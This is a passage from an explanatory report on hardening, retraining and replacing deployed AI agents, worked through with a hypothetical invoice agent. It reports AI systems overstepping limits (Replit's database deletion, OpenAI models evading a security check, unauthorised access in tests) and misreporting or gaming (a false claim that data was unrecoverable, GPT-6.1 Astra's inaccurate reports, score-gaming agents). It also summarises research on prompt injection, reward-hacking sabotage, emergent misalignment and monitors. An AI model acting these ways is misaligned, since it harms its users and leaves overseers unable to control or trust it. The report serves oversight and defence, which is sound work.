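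Hardening often means giving an agent less autonomy. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at this figure, and it sells advice on the problem. The figure also combines demotion with decommissioning, so it can't be used to estimate how often hardening will be enough.

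An operator can also harden an agent without changing its level, because an agent's ability to act is separate from what it can access. For example, the IT department could remove the invoice agent's forgotten access to the subsidiary's accounts and still let it schedule the parent company's payments on its own.

An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. The manufacturer could let its agent pay familiar accounts without approval but require approval for new or changed ones. Suppose 300 payments a month need approval, and each takes five minutes because the clerk phones the supplier. The approvals would take 25 hours and cost €1,000 a month, far less than checking every payment for one minute, and each check would be more thorough.

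Gartner warns that heavy controls on simple agents slow work and encourage staff to build their own tools without permission. An agent that only summarises invoices for the person who asked doesn't need the same controls as one that pays them.

### Which failures can a rule stop?

The table tests the criterion on several failures of the invoice agent.

| Failure | What a rule could check | Is hardening enough? |
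|---|---|---|
| Payment to an unknown account | The account number against the supplier's record | Yes, if the agent can't edit the record |
| Duplicate payment | The supplier and invoice number against past payments | Mostly, but a renumbered invoice gets through |
| Endless repetition of a search | The number of steps per invoice | Yes |
| Miscounted payment deadline | The date, which ordinary code can calculate | Yes |
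| Disputed invoice paid after the agent misreads the buyer's email | Whether the buyer has released the invoice in the accounting system | Yes, if buyers record it there |
| 300 wrong bookings across many valid accounts | Nothing reliable | No |

The disputed invoice shows that an operator can sometimes replace an agent's judgement with a rule. The manufacturer can require buyers to click a button, so that the agent doesn't have to interpret "fine by me, I suppose". But somebody has to maintain each rule, and with enough of them the manufacturer would have rebuilt ordinary accounting software around its agent.

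Human approval could in principle catch the wrong bookings too, but it would cost too much. The rise from 100 to 300 errors costs about €1,000 a month if each extra error takes €5 of a clerk's time to repair, plus whatever harm the undiscovered errors do to the accounts. Having a clerk check all 10,000 bookings, at one minute each, would cost about €6,700.

That calculation changes if the errors cluster. Suppose 150 of the 200 extra errors come from three suppliers that together send 400 invoices a month. A rule that passes those invoices to a clerk, who spends one minute on each, costs about €270 and avoids up to €750 of repairs. The manufacturer should look for such clusters before deciding that hardening can't help.

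Spending limits are an exception to the criterion because they don't detect failures. They work if the operator can tolerate the worst loss they allow. They are therefore useful against a forged payment, but a limit on the number of bookings would block the agent's correct work along with its errors.

A second model could also recognise some failures of judgement that no simple rule describes. Like the reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank, it might reduce them, but the manufacturer can't rely on it to stop them the way it can rely on a missing permission.

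### How far defences reduce prompt injection

Prompt injection attacks, like the fraudster's, hide instructions in material the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large public competition in which participants tried to find such attacks. The security company Gray Swan held the competition with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers.

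The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in simulated tasks, including triaging email and fixing code. In most tasks, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call tools, as the invoice agent does, compared with 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

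CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once, and that more capable models weren't consistently more robust. An operator therefore can't assume a model with better general scores is harder to attack.

These rates probably overstate the danger from a single forged invoice. The participants saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a fraudster writing to the manufacturer would have to guess. But fraudsters can keep trying, and successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts. If the manufacturer received 20 such invoices a month and the competition's rates applied, about one a year would succeed against the most robust model and nearly two a month against the least robust.

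The competition tested models from 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows how much newer models and safeguards have improved on the competition's results. For models with reasoning mode on, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
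|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Operating a screen, Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and screen tests, and ten in the browser tests. In the screen tests with safeguards on, only about 5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but repeated attempts led to at least one success in more than half of the scenarios.

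In the coding tests, moving to the newer model helped more than adding safeguards to the old one. In the browser tests, the safeguards helped more, perhaps because they included both the probes that inspect inputs and the classifier that blocks actions. An operator therefore can't use results from one setting to predict whether hardening or changing models will help more in another.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result applies only with the full safeguards on, and it is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes that preventing it in general is impossible, but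 that defences against specific cases are getting much better.

Some filters are much more effective than others built for the same purpose. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. An operator who knew only that the product had a filter couldn't have told whether to expect the 7.6% rate or the 1.4% rate.

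An operator also has to find out whether the published safeguards cover its own agent. VentureBeat pointed out that the browser figures for Opus 4.8 came from Anthropic's own products, and that customers who call the model from their own software don't get those safeguards. The manufacturer calls its rented model from its own software, so it would have to build and test its own safeguards.

Developers are hard to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, according to VentureBeat, while Meta reported that its filters cut the attack success rate on a public test from 17.6% to 1.75%. Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's came from attackers who refined their methods. Dziemian and colleagues note that such attackers have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. TechRepublic's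 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks well but did worse against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an invoice agent.

A newer Gray Swan test compares the models more directly. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 2.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these results and ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the rival models may have had some.

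For the manufacturer, permissions matter more than any of these percentages. If its agent can pay only the accounts in the supplier records and can't edit those records, a successful injection might still get a false invoice approved, but it can't redirect the money to a new account. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such defences, which restrict what an agent can do and stop untrusted material from controlling it.

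### Routine approvals and blocked work

A serious objection to hardening is that its controls are weaker in practice than on paper. Gartner warns that human approval can become less reliable when reviewers are rushed or tired, and can create a false sense of safety. That is plausible for a clerk who approves 9,500 payments a month, nearly all of them correct, but Gartner gives no figures.

The available data are indirect. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent are less likely than new ones to approve each step, perhaps because they have learned when to trust it or perhaps because they have grown tired of approving. Anthropic also found that its own staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept some of the environments in use too long. Reviewing a training environment is quite different from approving a payment, but dismissing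 a correct warning is a similar mistake in both.

The manufacturer can measure how well its approvals work. Each month, it could add 20 faulty payments to the clerks' queue, blocked from being sent, and count how many the clerks reject. If they reject only 12, it shouldn't treat approval as a reliable barrier. Twenty is a small sample, so several months would give a better estimate.

The approval screen should show the bank account and order from the accounting system alongside the agent's summary. Most of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition left no sign in the agent's final reply, so a clerk who read only that reply would have had no reason to object.

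Filters can also fail by blocking too much. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which a small model ran behind PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags. Under one type of attack, the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks, because the filter discarded data the agent needed along with the attack. This figure doesn't show how much work the filter would disrupt when the agent isn't under attack.

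Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose five of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices contain hidden instructions, and its filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest invoices. In an average month it would flag about 100 honest invoices and four or five malicious ones. Discarding them all would leave about 100 honest suppliers unpaid. Having a clerk check them would take about nine hours a month at five minutes each, which is probably manageable. The clerk would need to know that about one in 23 flagged invoices is malicious, or they might get used to false alarms and start approving invoices without checking them properly.

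### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database from a project by Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin reported that he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent also wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

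Replit's agent was already in service, and the evidence against it was one severe and obvious failure. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, easier restoration from backups, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Replit kept the agent available while it made these changes, so the company didn't need to set a condition for returning it to service.

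This failure fits the criterion well. Lemkin's instruction depended on the model following it, but an agent with access only to a development copy can't delete the live database, however badly it misjudges the situation. The planning mode resembles Gartner's "advise" level, where a person carries out the proposed changes.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harder case, involving a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI was monitoring the model in limited internal use and had not released it generally. On one task, it posted its results to a public website, although its instructions said to post them only to an internal chat. On another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and continued after a security check blocked it.

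OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured this behaviour. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Rules about single actions are therefore a poor defence against an agent that keeps looking for ways around them.

OpenAI suspended internal access and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

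By the 20 July 2026 announcement, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. But it didn't publish the number of replays or a pass mark set in advance, and a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour exactly. The model's better memory for instructions may also explain part of the improvement. The case shows that a monitor can catch some failures spread over several actions, but OpenAI didn't rely on hardening alone.

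The new safeguards also interrupted valid work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to pause fewer runs unnecessarily. Users can let a run continue if they find the monitor raised a false alarm.

### The pauses after the summer 2026 incidents

The next suspensions involved models being tested rather than deployed agents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, and an outside company had mistakenly left internet access open. Days later, UK AISI reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions in a test for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

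Nobody noticed the earliest Anthropic incident for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic says it had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests were over. In a later analysis, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It resumed its own tests after moving the high-risk ones to stronger isolation and adding a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside tests resumed under new rules that require testers to check the isolation beforehand, state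 the boundaries in every prompt and monitor each run live. Most training also restarted, but some high-risk environments stayed off until someone could review them by hand.

OpenAI also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July evaluation, as Axios reported in August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again and would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is confident enough, but a reviewer could inspect the specific controls that Anthropic named. When Anthropic announced those controls, however, it was still planning an independent review, and OpenAI had already published one, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing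 after recent cyber incidents* noted.

These incidents don't show how often an invoice agent with ordinary safeguards would fail, because the testers had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and set them tasks that reward getting around obstacles. Relying on one setting is still dangerous, because an administrator could accidentally restore the invoice agent's right to edit bank details. The IT department should therefore try such an edit from the agent's account every month and confirm that the accounting system rejects it.

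The manufacturer could also borrow Anthropic's practice of restoring activities separately. Suppose it suspends its agent after a payment to a forged account. The agent could return at the "advise" level once the IT department has removed its right to edit supplier records. It could schedule payments with approval once it has processed copies of past forged invoices on a test system without paying an unlisted account. To act alone again, it might need a month in which the clerks' sample showed a normal success rate and the payment rule blocked every planted test payment. If the rule worked but the agent still booked invoices to the wrong accounts, the manufacturer would have solved the fraud problem but would need a different remedy for the booking errors.

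## When does retraining or a new model help?

Retraining or a new model helps when the fault is in the model and no outside control can prevent the failure at a reasonable cost. The invoice agent's 300 wrong bookings across many valid accounts may come from such a fault. They may also come from an outdated instruction or a changed tool, in which case changing the model would be expensive and wouldn't fix the cause.

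### Four changes that people call retraining

The simplest change that people call retraining is to edit the agent's instructions or skills, which leaves the weights alone.

Fine-tuning on production data continues the model's training on examples of the agent's own work. The manufacturer might collect 5,000 past invoices, each with the account a clerk confirmed. Each example adjusts the weights slightly, making the model more likely to choose the confirmed account.

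Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked answers. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule (the reward) rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. People also call replacing the model "retraining", but strictly speaking, the term covers only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Change | Faults it can reach | Faults it usually can't reach | Use for the invoice agent |
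|---|---|---|---|
| Editing instructions or skills | Missing, outdated or conflicting rules | A weakness that persists however clearly someone words the rule | "Book laptops under €1,000 as office costs" |
| Fine-tuning on production data | Habits that are easier to show than to describe | Errors that the data also contain; facts that change often | Choosing between similar accounts |
| Reinforcement learning | Behaviour over several steps that someone can score | Anything the score leaves out | Knowing when to stop and ask a clerk |
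| Model swap | General weaknesses in reading, reasoning or resisting attacks; high fees | Rules and facts that only the company knows | Reading invoices in Portuguese |

None of these changes repairs a broken tool, though fine-tuning can hide the fault. When the accounting software stopped including tax in order totals, the manufacturer could have trained the model to match an invoice for €1,190 to an order for €1,000. But the model would then also accept a tax-exempt supplier's invoice that was 19% too high. Repairing the tool's code is cheaper and avoids this error.

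Retraining is also a poor way to replace a lost memory entry. If an agent loses its note about a supplier's freight rule, training could put the rule into the weights, but nobody could read it there or delete it when the supplier changed its practice. Switching to a new model doesn't restore the note and can cause further losses.

Production data also contain the agent's old mistakes. Suppose the agent booked 300 invoices wrongly last month and the clerks corrected 100 of them. If the manufacturer fine-tunes on those records, the other 200 go into training as correct answers. That may do little harm if the errors are scattered. If most of them are laptops booked as equipment, training will strengthen the error the manufacturer wanted to remove. The clerk's random checks are a cleaner source, and at 324 a month they provide almost 3,900 verified examples a year. The manufacturer has to keep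 some of these out of training to test the retrained agent.

Most of the difficulty in reinforcement learning is in designing the reward. If a manufacturer rewarded its agent for every invoice it finished without a clerk, the agent would probably stop asking for help.

Developers have reported large gains from training on behaviour they can score. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's result, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of those techniques alone. After its summer security incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive production models. It suspects updated training environments are responsible for the decline, but it could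 not identify a single root cause of the problem.

### When to retrain

An organisation that can retrain its model still has to decide when. It could retrain on a fixed schedule, whenever monitoring detects drift, or only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

Suppose one round of fine-tuning costs the manufacturer €9,000 in data preparation, computing and tests. Fine-tuning every quarter then costs €36,000 a year, even if the agent never gets worse. But a fixed schedule doesn't require the manufacturer to detect a decline, which matters if it can't measure the agent's error rate.

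Retraining only when drift is detected avoids most of that expense in a year with little drift. But the CUSUM rule for the invoice agent raises a false alarm about once a year, so a company that retrained after every alarm would waste about €9,000 a year. Even a true alarm isn't enough reason to retrain, because a fall in the success rate doesn't show whether new weights would raise it.

The third policy requires an estimate. A fall in the agent's success rate from 92% to 88% costs the manufacturer €2,000 a month in extra repairs. If fine-tuning would recover three of the four points, it would save €1,500 a month and pay for itself in six months. If the developer plans to withdraw the model in four months, the manufacturer shouldn't fine-tune it, because the savings wouldn't cover the cost.

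Now suppose that a better instruction, which takes an afternoon to write, would recover two points. Fine-tuning would then add only one more, worth €500 a month, and would take 18 months to pay for itself. Retraining should therefore be compared with the best cheaper remedy, because comparing it with doing nothing exaggerates its value.

Research on conventional models supports weighing costs in this way. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents Cara, an algorithm that repeatedly decides whether to keep or retrain a model. Cara estimates how much accuracy the old model is losing on the predictions users currently request, and weighs this loss against the cost of retraining. On artificial data, it performed about as well as the best decisions possible with hindsight. On real datasets, it was more accurate and retrained less often than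 policies based on drift detection.

The benefit of retraining is hard to predict because a company rarely has many past retrainings to learn from. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts how a model's performance will change and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty when deciding whether to retrain. The method beat existing ones on seven datasets, all of them classification tasks.

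Neither study tested a language-model agent. A company can often retrain a conventional model, which does only one task, from scratch on its latest records. Fine-tuning a language model may damage any of the thousands of things it already does. An agent's operator should therefore also budget for finding and repairing such damage, which could easily cost more than the computing.

The three policies also work well together for the invoice agent. The manufacturer could review whether to retrain every six months, investigate when the drift alarm goes off, and pay for new weights only if the estimate is better for them than for an edit or a swap.

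### What fine-tuning can break

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks missing from its new training data. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on one task after another and retested their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension (*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*). They found forgetting in models with one billion to seven billion parameters, and the larger models in that range forgot more. An invoice agent fine-tuned on a year of German invoices might get better at booking those but worse at reading Portuguese ones.

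The training method affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared fine-tuning on worked answers with reinforcement learning that reached the same performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, whereas training on worked answers can move the model far from its old behaviour.

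Safety behaviour is also easy to lose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, with nothing harmful added, and then tested them with 330 harmful requests. The share that GPT-3.5 Turbo fully answered rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For the small open model Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

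*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) investigates which harmless training examples make a model less safe. The researchers selected 100 harmless examples whose effect on a Llama 2 model resembled that of harmful ones. After training on these, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, and a reader could inspect such a dataset line by line and find nothing wrong with it. Invoices consist largely of lists and sums, so the manufacturer shouldn't assume that they are safe to train on.

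Those models are now very old, but the problem also appears in agents. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless agent tasks, such as using websites. The models became better at these tasks, but also more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. The researchers restored much of the refusal behaviour by automatically adding a short piece of text to the start of each response. This is a form of hardening, and it shows that repairing a safety loss from training doesn't always require more training.

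### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for dictators and the view that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

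Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code therefore wasn't enough by itself to cause misalignment. The models that did become misaligned seem to have generalised from examples of an assistant harming a user who had not agreed to it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, so this kind of damage may be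 easy to repair once someone notices it.

Misalignment is harder to notice when it appears only in agent work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real training environments where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in some agent tasks.

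The researchers had made cheating unusually likely, so the 12% isn't a forecast for normal training. But an operator's records could also contain examples of cheating. Suppose the manufacturer's staff sometimes split a €6,000 invoice into two of €3,000 to stay under the €5,000 approval limit. An agent trained on those records might learn only to split invoices, or it might learn that getting around controls is acceptable. Nobody has tested that example. The manufacturer should remove such records before training, then test the agent afterwards on tasks unrelated to invoices.

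### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, shows how retraining can go wrong even at a company with far more tests than most operators have. The fullest account is OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so the evidence is not independent.

The update combined several changes to the model's training, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people often give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. In OpenAI's early assessment, however, the changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and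 urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impression, and later said this was the wrong decision.

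OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal data. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model in every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

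About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned to see the company deploy a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's model specification already discouraged sycophancy.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

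Releasing the update more slowly would have exposed fewer people to the fault but might not have revealed it. OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group, but judged it by how much those users liked it, the same measure that had gone wrong in training. If the manufacturer trains its agent to avoid corrections by clerks, it can't use the number of corrections to judge the result. It needs a separate measure, such as having a second clerk check a random sample of the agent's work without seeing its explanations.

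### Automated researchers and ten known faults

Training works much better against faults that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study with Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents retrain small open models such as Qwen3.5-2B. The ten target faults included sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and concealing uncertainty.

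For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It saw the other agents' results before trying again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate monitor checked their code to enforce this.

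The researchers designed the score so that narrow fixes would do poorly. They ran three to five tests of the same fault and measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed on each. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

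According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. An operator that keeps retraining until its model scores well on a single set of 200 old invoices should expect the same problem.

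On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. Each researcher had one attempt, but the agents' result was the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The human proposals are more useful as evidence of side effects. Researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and for three of these, no proposal both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities.

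In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the researchers also rejected methods that made any of the ten faults significantly worse or taught the model to refuse harmless requests.

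The work is cheap by the standards of research. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, plus processor rental. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, so the agents doing this work also need supervision.

The study doesn't show that automated retraining would have prevented the GPT-4o failure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the agents would have had no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The GPT-4o update, in which a new reward weakened the effect of an old one, suggests that they might not.

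### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

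The faults seem to have come with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within authorised limits. Similarly, an invoice agent that tries harder to match every invoice will leave fewer for the clerks, but it may also edit a purchase order to make the numbers agree.

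A guardrail can't easily detect a misleading report about a long task, and the user relies on that report to decide what to check, so this fault is a better candidate for training than for hardening. OpenAI could have released the model with more guardrails, but it has not given this as its reason for not doing so.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the delay as time to establish stronger safeguards, but doesn't explain how much of the change came from further training. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1.

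OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant than its predecessor to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and adjusted its refusals in response. So even a developer that retests each model against old attacks can produce a version that is less resistant than the last. An operator that moves to a newer model because of its predecessor's safety results is relying on tests of the wrong model.

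### Changing a model step by step

Before changing a deployed agent, the manufacturer should pin its current model and save copies of its instructions and memory. Pinning means that the agent requests one exact version of the model instead of the newest one. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends pinning for agents that help to run chemical plants, though a rented model may still change without notice.

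It can then replay recorded work by giving the new version the invoices from old traces, along with the results that the tools returned at the time. Vyas and colleagues advise judging such replays by whether the resulting action is acceptable, not by how closely the text resembles the old output. They also treat the output format as a fixed contract, because they expect an update to break the format more often than the reasoning. If the old model wrote "1190.00" and the new one writes "€1,190", the payment tool may reject every invoice. Vyas and colleagues give no figures for these claims. Recordings also lack results for any search that the old version never made, so part of the replay has to run on a copy of the accounting system.

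The regression test comes next, with pass marks the manufacturer wrote down beforehand. It should include the 200 old invoices, every serious failure so far, forged invoices with hidden text, and some tasks outside the agent's usual work. OpenAI similarly retested GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds.

The method of comparing results also matters. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the margin of error around the new score lay entirely below the margin around the old one. With 200 invoices, an agent whose success rate had fallen from 92% to 84% would pass under that rule, though at full volume it would mishandle 800 more invoices a month. Comparing the two versions invoice by invoice is much more sensitive. Suppose the new version fails on 20 invoices that the old one got right, and succeeds on four that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally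 good, a result at least that bad for the new one would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

A version that passes can move to a shadow run, in which it processes live invoices alongside the old version but can't pay anything. Two weeks would cost about €500 in extra model fees. The clerk needs to look only at invoices on which the versions disagree, since the others can't show which version is better. Each version needs its own memory, or the new one's notes will affect the old one's payments.

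A shadow run can't show the consequences of the new version's actions, such as a supplier's reply to its email. The manufacturer therefore first gives it real authority over a small share of the work, which engineers call a canary release. If the new version handled a random 5% of the invoices, or 500 a month, it would take about three weeks to collect the 324 that the clerk has to check. So few invoices can't rule out a rare disaster, so the agent's permissions have to protect against one.

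*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It lists canary releases among the controls that an agent must not be able to bypass. It reports fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change live systems. The sequence of steps therefore rests on sound engineering practice, borrowed mostly from ordinary software, rather than on experiments with agents.

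Before the canary release starts, the manufacturer should write down which results will end it. These could be one payment to an unlisted account or 34 failures in the first 324 checks. Someone has to be able to roll back without calling a meeting. The old version should stay ready to run, with its saved instructions and memory, and the IT department should practise switching back to it once while nothing is wrong. If the new version has paid some invoices, the old one needs a list of them, or it may pay them again.

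## When should an agent be retired, and how?

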